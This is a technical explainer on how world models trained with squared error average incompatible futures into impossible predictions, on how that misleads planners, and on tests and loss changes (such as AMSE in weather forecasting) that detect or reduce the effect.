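# World models that average incompatible futures, and what this does to planning

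## What a model trained on squared error predicts, and how agents plan with it

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next in an environment from its present state, or an agent's observations of it, and usually an action. Agents use world models to compare actions before taking them. For example, a robot can reject a push that the model predicts would knock a cup off the table. The model is usually a neural network, and engineers often train it to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual outcomes, a loss called squared error or mean squared error (MSE). When one situation can lead to several outcomes, the prediction that minimises this loss is their average, which may be impossible. An agent that plans with this prediction may misjudge its own actions.

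Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the term "world model" to a control system described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea for deep learning in 2018, when they trained agents entirely inside simulations that a network had generated. People have since used the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts learned simulators, video generators and even models that output actions alongside predictions as world models. The part that matters here predicts dynamics. Zhu writes it as p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next observation given the history of observations and actions so far and the action under consideration.

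Many current world models predict a short vector, the latent state, instead of pixels. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state, and a predictor maps the current latent state and an action to the next one. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains such a system from raw video, and the predictor's loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next vectors. A second term stops the encoder from mapping every image to the same point, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. DINO-WM, an earlier model that predicts the features of a frozen image network, also uses a squared-error loss. The problem of averaging incompatible futures therefore applies to current models, although the mathematics behind it is old.

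### Three uses of a model in planning

The most direct way to plan with a world model is model predictive control. The planner proposes many action sequences and runs each through the model from the current state, feeding every prediction back in as the next input. Each resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout. The planner scores the rollouts, executes the beginning of the best plan, observes the result and plans again. Planners commonly search for good action sequences with the cross-entropy method. Maes and colleagues draw 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, roll each one out, and measure the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image. They keep the 30 sequences with the smallest distances, refit the Gaussian's mean and spread to those, and draw another 300. They allow up to 30 rounds in a block-pushing task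 and up to 10 in their other tasks. *LaLa-World* (2026), which describes a model that takes its actions as text, uses the same procedure.

Agents differ in how many actions they take before observing the environment again and replanning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) execute only the first action of each plan. Maes and colleagues execute the whole plan, which covers 25 environment steps, before replanning. Frequent replanning lets an agent recover from many wrong predictions, provided it can still undo the actions it took because of them.

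An agent can also use a model for practice. In the Dyna architecture, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1991, the agent uses each real transition to improve both its model and its value function, an estimate of the total future reward from a state. Between real steps, it gives the model a state and an action, gets back a predicted next state and reward, and updates the value function as if these had really occurred. The later Dreamer agents learn their behaviour entirely from imagined rollouts in latent space. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a software platform for this research, contrasts reinforcement learning, which optimises over many trajectories and stores the result in a policy, with model predictive control, which solves a short problem afresh at test time. In Dyna, a wrong prediction therefore introduces an error into the value function, which later observations correct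 only through further learning.

The third use is tree search, in which the planner builds a tree of possible futures one action at a time and spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising. MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules, searches this way through a learned latent model. All these methods commonly rely on what Zhu, borrowing a term from control theory, calls certainty equivalence, which means that the planner treats the learned model as if it were the environment and optimises accordingly.

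### Why squared error gives the mean

Let Y be the outcome that follows a given situation, c the single number that the model outputs for it, and μ the mean of Y. Since Y − c = (Y − μ) + (μ − c), squaring and averaging gives

E[(Y − c)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + (μ − c)².

The cross term drops out because Y − μ averages to zero. The variance E[(Y − μ)²] does not depend on c, so the expected loss is lowest at c = μ. For an image or a latent vector, the squared error is a sum over components, so the argument applies to each one separately. The model's prediction can depend only on its inputs, so μ is the conditional mean, the probability-weighted average of all outcomes that can follow those inputs.

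The median, rather than the mean, minimizes the expected absolute error, E|Y − c|. Raising c by a small amount d increases the error by d for every outcome below c and decreases it by d for every outcome above. Raising c therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above c, and lowering c reduces it as long as more than half lies below.

The trouble arises because neither result assumes anything about the shape of the distribution. Minimising squared error is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian of fixed width, whose mean is also its most likely value. A multimodal distribution has several likely outcomes with unlikely ones between them, and its mean can fall among the unlikely ones. *Video Prediction Using Score-Based Conditional Density Estimation* (Fiquet and Simoncelli, 2024) states that the expected next frame of a video tends to have low probability.

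### A cyclist and a fallen branch

A cyclist is riding ahead of a car towards a branch that blocks the middle of the lane. She is equally likely to swerve 2 m left or 2 m right, and nothing the car's camera has recorded indicates which. Her position, measured from the middle of the lane, will then be −2 m or +2 m.

A model that predicts 0 is wrong by 2 m every time, for a squared error of 4. A model that predicts +2 is right half the time and wrong by 4 m the other half, for an average squared error of (0 + 16)/2 = 8. Predicting −2 gives the same average. In general, a prediction c has an average squared error of 4 + c², which is lowest at c = 0, so training pushes the network towards predicting 0, even though the cyclist cannot be there because the branch is in the way.

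A planner can either overtake the cyclist on the left, along the line at −2 m, or wait behind her. A collision carries a penalty of 100 and waiting a penalty of 5. The model predicts that the cyclist will be at 0 m, which leaves the left side clear, so the planner assigns overtaking a penalty of 0 and overtakes. But she is on the left half the time, so the true expected penalty for overtaking is 0.5 × 100 = 50, ten times the penalty for waiting.

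The network is at the exact minimum of its loss, so training has not failed here. The planner computed the cost of the average outcome, C(E[Y]) = 0, but it needed the average cost, E[C(Y)] = 50. The two agree if the cost is linear in the predicted quantity, and the cost of a collision is far from linear. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for an agent that plans with LeWorldModel and must decide whether to cross thin ice. The predicted state lies between crossing and falling through, so no rollout contains the fall.

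Training on absolute error instead would hardly help at even odds, because every position from −2 to +2 has the same expected absolute error of 2. If the cyclist goes left 70% of the time, the mean is −0.8, where the cyclist can't be, while the median is −2, a real outcome. But a realistic prediction can still mislead a planner. If it works from −2, it ignores the 30% chance that the cyclist goes right, so it assigns no cost to overtaking on the right, when the expected cost is 30.

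### The same mean in images

In video the arithmetic runs pixel by pixel. Suppose the cyclist is dark and the road pale. A pixel on the left of the lane will be dark if she goes left and pale if she goes right, so its best value under squared error is a mid-grey, and the same holds on the right. The predicted frame contains two half-faded cyclists. Let her final position vary over a range instead of two points, and the ghosts run together into a smear. (The average of two images is thus a different thing from an image of the average position. What the mean preserves depends on the description that the model averages.)

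Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) gave an early account of this problem in video prediction in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*. They argued that when a pixel has two equally likely values, squared error favors their average, which blurs the image, and that absolute error reduces the blur without removing it. They trained convolutional networks on sports videos to predict the next frame from the previous four, then tested them on 378 clips of human actions, scoring only the regions that moved. They used peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic rescaling of squared error in which higher is better. The network trained on squared error scored 27.6 decibels, the one trained on absolute error scored 28.7, and repeating the last frame scored 28.6. For the following frame, which the networks predicted using their own output, squared error scored 22.5, absolute error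 23.8 and repeating the last frame 26.3.

Averaging cannot fully explain why the network scored worse than a copied frame. The measure is itself built on squared error, so a true conditional mean should score about as well as any prediction can. The network had evidently not reached the mean, perhaps because it had trained on small patches from a different collection of videos. The experiment does support the comparison between losses. Every alternative that Mathieu and colleagues tried beat squared error, including one that used a second network trained to tell real frames from predicted ones.

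A synthetic experiment by Fiquet and Simoncelli isolates the averaging better. Two disks of equal size move towards each other, and the two frames given to the network contain no cue about which will pass in front. The network's one-step least-squares estimate is a blurry mixture of both possibilities. When Fiquet and Simoncelli fed such estimates back in to predict further ahead, as planners that use rollouts do, the image became uninformative within a few steps.

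When a latent-space model averages two futures, the result is another latent vector, so there is no blur to see. That vector may correspond to no observation, or it may lie near the encoding of an unrelated scene.

### Expectation, sample and distribution models

*Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of model by what they return. An expectation model returns the mean next state, which is 0 for the cyclist. A sample model returns one random next state, −2 on some calls and +2 on others. A distribution model returns every possible next state with its probability, which here means −2 and +2 at one half each.

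The distribution model holds the most information, but it can become unmanageably large. If a state has m components, the mean of the next state takes m numbers, the second moments take m × m, the third m × m × m, and so on. Sample models avoid this because each output is no bigger than a state. But their outputs are random, so the planner must draw several samples per action to learn what might happen, which multiplies the branches of a search. An expectation model is appealing because it is compact and gives the same output every time, but it describes the next state only partially. Wan and colleagues give the example of two yes-or-no features that each occur with probability 0.5 and never together. The mean, (0.5, 0.5), shows how often each feature occurs but not that they exclude each other.

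They point out that the information lost depends on the features, since a third feature for "both at once" would restore the missing fact. The same is true of the cyclist. If her position is a single coordinate, the mean is 0, and a planner can't read the collision risk from it. With two features instead, "on the left" and "on the right", the mean is (0.5, 0.5), which gives the risk directly.

### Chance, ignorance and hidden facts

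So far the cyclist's swerve has been a matter of chance. Machine learning researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty and contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the learner's lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Uncertainty about whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric. A reader may be just as unsure whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but this uncertainty is epistemic because the reader can look the word up. For a world model, Chua and colleagues equate epistemic uncertainty with a shortage of training data and expect it to vanish as the data grow without limit. A single network trained on squared error represents neither kind of uncertainty, because it returns one point and no spread.

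Models average mainly in response to aleatoric uncertainty, and more data do not prevent this. A network trained on three recorded swerves, all to the left, will predict −2. After three thousand swerves, it will predict something close to 0. The extra data have removed its epistemic uncertainty about cyclists but moved its prediction closer to the impossible position.

The textbook rule that more data remove epistemic uncertainty also needs a qualification, because more data from the same source may not help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this. Suppose cyclists in some country always pass obstacles on the same side, but a model's training footage contains no obstacles. No amount of similar footage would reveal which side they use, but one clip from a different source, showing a cyclist swerve around an obstacle, would.

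Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance also depends on which features are observed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes which overlap on one feature, and so look random, can separate cleanly once a second feature is added. If the cyclist always glances over her shoulder towards the side she is about to take, the direction of her swerve is certain given footage that captures the glance, but remains random given footage that misses it.

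Averaging occurs even in a world without chance. *Prediction Under Uncertainty with Error-Encoding Networks* (Henaff, Zhao and LeCun, 2017) lists three sources of uncertainty: a process may be random, it may be deterministic but only partly observed, or it may be too complex for the model's capacity. Partial observation is common. Zhu's formula for the next observation sums over every hidden state and every environment compatible with the history, so the sum can contain many outcomes even if each of these leads to exactly one. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) gives the example of a robot in a kitchen it has not yet looked around. The fridge has a definite location, but a predictor with a single output must predict what is to the right before the robot has turned.

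If a model isn't given the agent's actions, it can average over the futures that different actions would lead to. Henaff and colleagues trained a squared-error network on the video game Breakout without the player's moves as input. In its predictions, the static background stayed sharp while the paddle grew blurrier with every frame. Most world models used for planning take the action as an input, which removes this source of averaging but not the others.

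Limited capacity has much the same effect. If a network cannot tell two situations apart, it must make the same prediction for both, and squared error makes that prediction the average of what follows each. An encoder that compresses an image into a short vector may cause this by discarding the cyclist's glance, even when the camera has caught it. Wan and colleagues show that the best possible expectation model then predicts the average outcome over all states that share the same features, weighted by how often each state occurred in the training data. The weights therefore depend on the policy that collected the data. If 70% of the recorded cyclists glanced left and the encoder dropped the glance, the model will predict −0.8 m for every cyclist, including one who has just looked right.

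## Testing whether a trained model averages its futures

Developers can't see averaging by inspecting a latent vector, so they have to measure it. The easiest test compares the variation in the model's predictions with the variation in the actual outcomes, and needs only recordings held out of training. Testing the model in a small artificial environment is more direct, but the environment takes work to build. Finding the cause of the averaging requires retraining the model several times.

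### Predictions that vary too little

Suppose the cyclist glances over her shoulder before she swerves, and 80% of the time she swerves to the side she glanced towards. After a glance to the right, her average position is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 m. After a glance to the left, it is −1.2 m. A network that minimises squared error predicts these two values, so over many cyclists its predictions have a standard deviation of 1.2 m. The real positions have a standard deviation of 2 m. The ratio of the two standard deviations is 0.6, and the correlation between predictions and outcomes is also 0.6.

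The two numbers always agree at the minimum of the loss, as Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show with a short derivation. Let the outcome Y have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the forecast X have mean 0, standard deviation s and correlation r with Y. Then

E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] = s² + 1 − 2rs,

which is lowest at s = r. The variance of the best forecast is therefore r² times the real variance. With r = 0.6, it keeps 36% of the variance and removes 64%. Its expected squared error is 0.64, while a forecast with the same correlation and realistic variability (s = 1) has an error of 0.80. Subich and colleagues assume normal distributions, but the algebra uses only means, variances and the correlation, so it holds for the cyclist too.

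To run the test on a world model, a developer computes the ratio of standard deviations and the correlation for each component of the predicted state. If both are well below 1 and roughly equal, the model is averaging. A ratio near 1 with a low correlation means that the model predicts single outcomes, often the wrong ones, or that its output contains noise. Changes in the state work better for this test than the state itself, because a component that seldom changes correlates almost perfectly with its prediction, however badly the model predicts the changes. The test should also cover the horizon over which the agent plans, since a model can predict well one step ahead and badly after twenty.

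A low ratio does not prove that the predictions are impossible. If the outcomes follow a single bell curve, training on squared error shrinks the spread of the predictions just as much, but the mean is the most likely outcome. Plotting the distributions of predictions and outcomes helps to tell these cases apart. For example, *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) reports that an operational European weather model trained on squared error predicts too many half-cloudy skies, while weather stations mostly record clear or fully overcast ones.

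### Variability at different scales

A single ratio for a whole image or weather map can hide the problem, because large patterns are easier to predict than small ones and contribute most of the variance. Weather researchers therefore split each map into waves of different lengths. On a globe these are called spherical harmonics, and the wavenumber k is roughly the number of wavelengths that fit around the Earth, so k = 100 corresponds to about 400 km. The power spectrum, PSDₖ, is the total squared strength of the waves at wavenumber k. The coherence, Cohₖ, is the correlation between the forecast waves and the real ones. For a forecast x and a real map y, squared error becomes

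MSE = Σₖ [PSDₖ(x) + PSDₖ(y) − 2√(PSDₖ(x) PSDₖ(y)) Cohₖ(x, y)].

This has the same form as s² + 1 − 2rs, and it is lowest when the amplitude ratio √(PSDₖ(x)/PSDₖ(y)) equals the coherence at every scale. So the best forecast keeps the large patterns and weakens the small ones.

Subich and colleagues observed this in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts global weather six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by rollout. They tracked how a low-resolution version predicted temperature waves of about 400 km during training. After a brief adjustment from random output, the amplitude ratio and the coherence moved almost together. The network first smoothed these waves heavily, then partly restored them as it learned to predict their positions. When training moved on to rollouts of up to three days, the network smoothed longer forecasts more.

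Meteorologists explain the smoothing by a "double penalty". If a storm will hit one of two neighbouring towns, with equal odds, a forecast that names the wrong town is penalised twice, once for the storm it missed and once for the storm it wrongly predicted. Its squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. Naming the right town gives an error of 0, so naming either town averages 1, the same as forecasting no storm. Forecasting half a storm in each town gives only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

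The penalty for misplacing a feature depends on the feature's size. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) models a feature as a wave of amplitude A and finds that a displacement adds a squared error of A²(1 − cos φ), where φ is the displacement expressed as an angle, with 360° for a full wavelength. A displacement of 50 km adds about 1,300 times as much squared error for a 200 km wave as for an 8,000 km wave of the same amplitude. (The paper's approximation for small displacements gives 1,600.) Leaving the wave out adds A²/2, so a misplaced wave produces a larger error than no wave once it is off by more than a sixth of its wavelength.

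Garg and colleagues also compared the spectra of ten weather models with those of real weather. One day ahead, all ten matched closely. By day five, the seven models trained on squared error had lost energy at fine scales, although their architectures ranged from graph networks to transformers. For one standard variable, they had lost more than half the energy at wavelengths below about 500 km, and by day 15 this had spread to wavelengths below about 1,300 km. The three models trained on other losses kept their fine detail, though one had too much. Most of these models differ in several ways, but two come from the same European centre and share an architecture and data sources. Of those two, only the one trained on squared error lost fine detail.

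Evaluations that use squared error reward the same smoothing. *Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026) compared its weather model PARADIS with FuXi, whose forecasts lose much of their variability after about day five. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, PARADIS had the smaller root mean squared error at one, three and five days, but at ten days FuXi's error was 634 and PARADIS's was 748. A developer who looked only at the ten-day error would have preferred the model that averaged more.

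### A loss that keeps the detail

Subich and colleagues then changed the loss so that fading a wave no longer pays. Squared error can be rearranged as

MSE = Σₖ [(√PSDₖ(x) − √PSDₖ(y))² + 2√(PSDₖ(x) PSDₖ(y)) (1 − Cohₖ(x, y))].

The first term penalises waves of the wrong strength and the second penalises waves in the wrong place. But the second term is multiplied by the strength of the forecast waves, so a model can reduce it by weakening them. The adjusted loss, AMSE, puts the larger of the two powers in that position:

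AMSE = Σₖ [(√PSDₖ(x) − √PSDₖ(y))² + 2 max(PSDₖ(x), PSDₖ(y)) (1 − Cohₖ(x, y))].

Under AMSE, weakening the forecast below the real strength increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In the earlier example with r = 0.6, the faded forecast has a loss of 0.64 under squared error and 0.96 under AMSE, while the full-strength forecast has a loss of 0.80 under both.

Subich and colleagues applied the new loss to a finished GraphCast model. Fine-tuning took about 26 GPU-days, whereas models of similar size take about a GPU-year to train from scratch. The effective resolution of the model's forecasts, meaning the finest scale at which they vary realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km on a grid with about 28 km spacing. When they repeated the fine-tuning with squared error or absolute error, the forecasts stayed too smooth, so the extra training does not explain the gain. The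 new model also predicted hurricanes of more realistic strength. Five days ahead, both versions predicted Hurricane Ian's position to within about 125 km, but the original made the storm far too weak.

The two resolution figures measure slightly different things. Subich and colleagues obtained 1,250 km as the wavelength at which five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their energy. The fine-tuned model never lost that much at fine scales, so for that model they used the wavelength below which its long forecasts had too much energy. Other thresholds give different figures. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), for instance, sets the limit at a loss of half the energy. The improvement is large under any of these definitions, but "eight times sharper" would be too exact.

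Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, later switched to AMSE as the loss for only the last 5% of a training run. The model regained fine detail in its one-day forecasts, and its root mean squared error hardly changed. AMSE can also serve as a check on a ranking. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for models of exoplanet climates, reports AMSE alongside the unadjusted error to see whether smoothing favours some methods over others. The adjusted error was 9 to 14% higher for every method, so smoothing had little effect on the comparison.

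A model trained with AMSE still predicts only one future and gives no probabilities, so it can mislead a planner just as the median can. To estimate the spread, Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts for the same moment, started at 12-hour intervals. They scored these ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards an ensemble for being close to the outcome and for having the right spread. Fine-tuning improved the score for most variables. For rain, it improved the score slightly at long range but worsened it at short range. They attribute this to rainfall being local and never negative, so a sum of waves describes it poorly.

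The same difficulty limits the method outside weather. Subich and colleagues expect it to help where the bands of a spectrum have a physical meaning, as in turbulent flow, but the components of a learned latent vector usually aren't in an order that would give such bands a meaning. A prediction can also have the correct spectrum without showing a possible future, because shifting each wave at random scrambles the picture but leaves the spectrum unchanged.

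### An environment whose futures can be listed

A recording contains only one future for each situation, so it can't show which other futures were possible. In an artificial environment, the developer can list all the possible futures. Porcher, Carion and colleagues built one in which a red square and a blue ball move around a box (*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, 2026). Whenever either shape hits a wall, it bounces off normally or goes back the way it came, with equal probability. The model sees 16 frames and predicts the next 16. Since it predicts latent features, a separate decoder reads the positions of the shapes from its output.

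The test uses two errors. The precision error is the average distance from each prediction to the nearest possible future, and it is high if the model predicts things that cannot happen. The recall error is the average distance from each possible future to the nearest prediction, and it is high if the model leaves out things that can happen. For the cyclist with two possible positions, −2 m and +2 m, the errors are as follows:

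| Predictions (m) | Precision error (m) | Recall error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 every time | 2 | 2 |
| +2 every time | 0 | 2 |
| −2, 0 and +2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| −2 and +2 | 0 | 0 |

Porcher and colleagues also combine the two errors into an "F1 error", their harmonic mean, but the errors are more informative separately because the combined figure can hide a failure. A harmonic mean lies close to the smaller of its two inputs. In the usual F1 score, where high values are good, this penalises a model for its weaker result. With errors, the smaller input is the better result, so the model that always predicts +2 has an F1 error of 0 even though it misses half the futures.

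On the bouncing shapes, a network with a single output had a precision error of 15.7 and a recall error of 18.8. DINO-WM, the latent world model described earlier, had errors of 16.1 and 19.9. The decoder accounts for only about 1 of these errors' value, since that is its error when given the true future features. The model that Porcher and colleagues designed to sample different futures had both errors below 5.

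A high precision error can also come from an inaccurate network. To rule this out, a developer can set the probability of reversal to zero and train the same network again. If the error mostly disappears, the branching caused it. A more direct check is to encode every listed future, average the encodings weighted by probability, and see whether the prediction lies closer to that average than to the encoding of any single future.

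The list grows quickly, since an object that hits the wall n times has 2ⁿ possible paths. For larger environments, the developer can sample futures by repeatedly restarting a simulator from a saved state, instead of listing them all. But restarting from one saved state also fixes everything the agent cannot see. To include uncertainty about these hidden facts, the developer has to vary them too, keeping them consistent with what the agent observed.

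Neither error measures whether the model's probabilities are right. A model that samples +2 m on 99% of its draws will eventually sample −2 m too, and both errors will then be 0. We also learn little from a box of shapes about how often a model meets real branching in traffic or in a kitchen. Each clip of real driving footage shows only one future, so Porcher and colleagues had to score the best of several samples. This is like measuring recall without precision, because one good sample is enough no matter how many of the others are impossible.

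### Blur from a model that is too small

When a model fails one of these tests, the developer needs to know why. Around 2020, many researchers in video prediction blamed underfitting, meaning that the networks lacked the capacity to reproduce even their training videos. *High Fidelity Video Prediction with Large Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) was the first thorough study of increasing capacity alone, and it found that predictions improved substantially. In *FitVid*, Babaeizadeh, Levine and colleagues (2021) introduced a network with 302 million parameters, about as many as the largest version of the earlier model. It used them more efficiently and could overfit standard datasets that the earlier model could not. When they trained the earlier model on randomly altered copies of the videos, a common remedy for overfitting, its predictions got worse, as one would expect from a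 model that had not yet fitted the originals.

This suggests training the same model at several sizes. If the blur shrinks as the model grows, at least part of it came from underfitting. The FitVid results do not show that size removes all blur, because FitVid and its predecessor take random numbers as an extra input and can therefore produce different futures for the same video. A network with one output and a squared-error loss can predict only one future for each video, and making it larger only brings that prediction closer to the conditional mean.

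A model can also make sharp but wrong predictions by copying its training data. On a dataset with only five people in its training videos, FitVid produced detailed human motion for new people, but their clothes changed partway through. The network had turned each person into someone from the training set and continued with a near copy of a training clip. Checking for close matches in the training data would reveal this, but measuring sharpness would not.

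A plateau in the error is also hard to interpret, because it may come from overfitting rather than the limit set by chance. Subramanian and colleagues trained weather models with between 0.7 million and 1.24 billion parameters. The error fell steadily with more computation, then levelled off in the two largest runs. Those runs had gone through the same data about 6 and 14 times, and the gap between training and validation error pointed to overfitting. In the same work, training on four-step rollouts reduced the forecast error and made the maps blurrier. The developer should therefore compare amplitude and coherence across model sizes, as well as error.

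Those two measures can show that seemingly unpredictable detail is predictable. Compared with GraphCast, PARADIS, which has a component that moves weather patterns along learned winds, had both higher amplitude and higher coherence at fine scales. Random noise could have increased the amplitude but not the coherence, so some of the detail that GraphCast smoothed away was predictable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, since PARADIS also uses a different loss. However, Pereira and colleagues found that removing the component that moves weather patterns, with everything else in the training unchanged, made coherence fall much sooner.

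### Blur from hidden facts

If a larger model does not help, a longer history may, because it can include a cue such as the cyclist's glance. The developer trains the model on increasingly long windows of history and measures the error at each length. If the glance always matched the side she took, a window long enough to include it would reduce the squared error from 4 to 0.

*Memory Prediction Excess* (2026) gives this test a theoretical basis. The average chance of predicting the next state correctly never falls as the memory gets longer, and it stops rising once the memory covers all the past steps that affect the next one. *Maximally predictive states* (2021) uses a similar fact in a procedure that adds past observations until the remaining uncertainty about the next step stops falling. A real network can still get worse with a longer window, because it must learn to use more inputs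 from the same amount of data. A useful control is to fill the extra frames with footage from another clip. The model then has just as many inputs but no new information, so any difference in error between the real and substituted frames is due to what the real frames contain.

How much history helps depends on the system. According to *Predictability of Observables of Dynamical Systems* (2026), even a short stretch of continuous observation is usually enough to determine what follows in smooth systems with finitely many variables. A noisy camera with a limited frame rate provides less information than continuous observation, so some of the blur may remain at any window length that is practical to train.

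*Decomposing Non-Markovian History Dependence* (2025) treats the uncertainty that remains given the whole history as inherent randomness in the process. For an agent with a camera, this is true only if the relevant facts have affected its observations. The robot in the unexplored kitchen, for example, cannot learn where the fridge is from a longer recording until it turns its head.

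## Deciding whether the average is good enough for planning

An averaged prediction can be badly wrong and still lead to the right action. In the cyclist example, the planner estimated the cost of overtaking on the left as 0 when the expected cost was 50, and this mattered because waiting cost only 5. If the cyclist were instead a carrier bag blowing about in the road, which costs 8 to hit, the expected cost of overtaking would be 4. The planner would still estimate it as 0, but it would be right to overtake because waiting costs more.

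The developer therefore needs to know whether averaging changes which action ranks first. For an action a, let P(a) be the cost of the mean outcome, which the planner computes, and let T(a) be the true expected cost. Call the difference, g(a) = T(a) − P(a), the gap. If the gap is the same for every action, the ranking stays the same. If it isn't, let â be the action that the planner picks and a* the best action. The planner picked â because P(â) ≤ P(a*), so

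T(â) − T(a*) ≤ g(â) − g(a*).

The agent loses at most the difference between the two gaps. For the cyclist, the gap is 50 for overtaking and 0 for waiting, so the agent can lose at most 50. It actually loses 50 − 5 = 45.

Averaging can make an uncertain action look better or worse than it is. If the cost is convex, meaning that it rises more and more steeply away from the ideal outcome, the cost of the average outcome is at most the average cost of the possible outcomes. The planner then underestimates the cost of uncertain actions, and a search through hundreds of candidates for the lowest predicted cost tends to select those actions. But if a task rewards only reaching a target, the mean outcome of a plan that reaches it half the time may miss it, so the planner rejects a plan worth trying.

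A developer can estimate the gaps from recorded data. For each recorded action, the developer subtracts the cost implied by the model's prediction from the cost that actually followed, then averages these differences for each kind of action. The estimate includes ordinary prediction errors, which is useful because they can change the ranking too. It covers only the actions that the agent took, in the situations where it took them. To cover the others, the developer can use a simulator that can restart from a saved state. For some problems, the developer can work out the answer from theory without measuring anything.

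### Noise that costs every action the same

Certainty equivalence, the habit of planning as if the model's prediction were certain, is usually a shortcut. In one class of control problems it is provably optimal. The next state there is a linear function of the present state s and the action a, plus a random disturbance w that averages to zero and does not depend on the action:

s′ = As + Ba + w.

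The cost is quadratic, s′ᵀQs′, where the matrix Q sets how much each kind of deviation matters. Write m = As + Ba for the mean next state. Then

E[(m + w)ᵀQ(m + w)] = mᵀQm + E[wᵀQw].

The cross terms drop out because w averages to zero. The last term does not contain the action, so the noise adds the same amount to the cost of every action, and the action that is best for the mean state also has the lowest expected cost. The argument extends to many steps if the disturbances are independent. If we work backwards from the final step, the cost of acting optimally from any state onwards is again quadratic plus a constant, so the same algebra applies at each step.

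The noise need not follow a bell curve. Suppose a camera drone follows the cyclist, and its loss is the square of its distance from her. If she is equally likely to be at −2 m or +2 m, the drone's expected loss at position d is ((d + 2)² + (d − 2)²)/2 = d² + 4. This is smallest at d = 0, directly above the branch, where she cannot be. The average prediction therefore gives the drone its best position, even though it misleads the car.

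Planning with the average outcome can lead to the wrong choice when the action affects the spread of outcomes. Suppose a robot has to stop on a mark, and the cost is its squared distance from the mark in metres. If it drives fast, it stops on the mark on average, with a standard deviation of 1 m. If it drives slowly, it stops 0.5 m short on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A planner that uses only the average positions calculates costs of 0 for fast and 0.25 for slow, so it chooses to drive fast. The expected costs are 1 and 0.26, so driving slowly is better. The average can also mislead the planner when there is a hard limit, such as a wall or the edge of a table, because the cost is then no longer quadratic.

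Many latent world models nearly meet these conditions because their planners score a plan by the squared distance between the predicted latent state z and the goal's latent state. The expected squared distance under a plan equals the squared distance from the average z to the goal, plus the total variance of z's components. Averaging therefore doesn't change the ranking of plans if this total variance is the same for every candidate. This holds only for ranking by expected squared distance, which may not be what the task rewards.

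### Values that are linear in the features

An agent that plans with a value function can meet a different condition. In Dyna, the planner moves the value of a state towards the expected reward r plus the discounted value of the next state, where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the value is linear, so that v(x) = wᵀx for a feature vector x and a vector of weights w. Then

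E[r + γv(x′)] = E[r] + γwᵀE[x′].

Wan and colleagues conclude that an expectation model produces the same update as the full distribution when the value function is linear. They advise anyone who uses an expectation model to use a linear value function, since the two updates will seldom agree otherwise.

Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can be any function of the state. With a feature for "on the left", whose mean is 0.5, a weight of −100 gives overtaking on the left its true expected value of −50. The two features that never occur together need a third feature, "both at once", whose mean is 0. If the agent loses 100 when both are present, a value function that multiplies their means predicts a loss of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25, while a linear one that uses the third feature correctly predicts no loss. Someone has to supply that feature or train a network to find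 it, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every feature.

The model itself should not be linear. In a problem with two states and a single feature, Wan and colleagues found that planning with the best linear model gave a value weight of 0.953, while the real data gave 8.89. They prove that planning with the best non-linear expectation model gives the same answer as the data, provided that planning starts from each situation as often as it occurs in the data. But a non-linear model cannot in general predict further steps from its own output, because applying it to the mean state does not give the mean of the states that follow.

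Wan and colleagues considered only how to evaluate a fixed policy. An agent that also chooses its actions has to take a maximum over their values, and *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the guarantee can then fail. In its counterexample, an action leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In state 2, action A earns 0 and action B earns −5, while in state 3, A earns −5 and B earns 0. The agent sees which state it has reached before it chooses again, so it can always earn 0. But if it plans from the average of the two states, it can't match its choice to the state, and it values both A and B at −2.5. It would then wrongly prefer an alternative worth a certain −1.

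The error arises when the agent stores a value for each action in each state. If it stores one value per state, states 2 and 3 are both worth 0, and so is their average. Kudashkina and colleagues saw the same failure in a simulated corridor of nine cells, where a third of all moves went the wrong way. Planning with action values never reached the best behaviour with a learned expectation model, but it did with the true model. They do not expect anyone to use expectation models for rollouts of several steps, since the expected next state may match no real observation. Most planners that use latent world models today roll them out for several steps, so this guarantee does not cover them.

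### A predicted state with the right value

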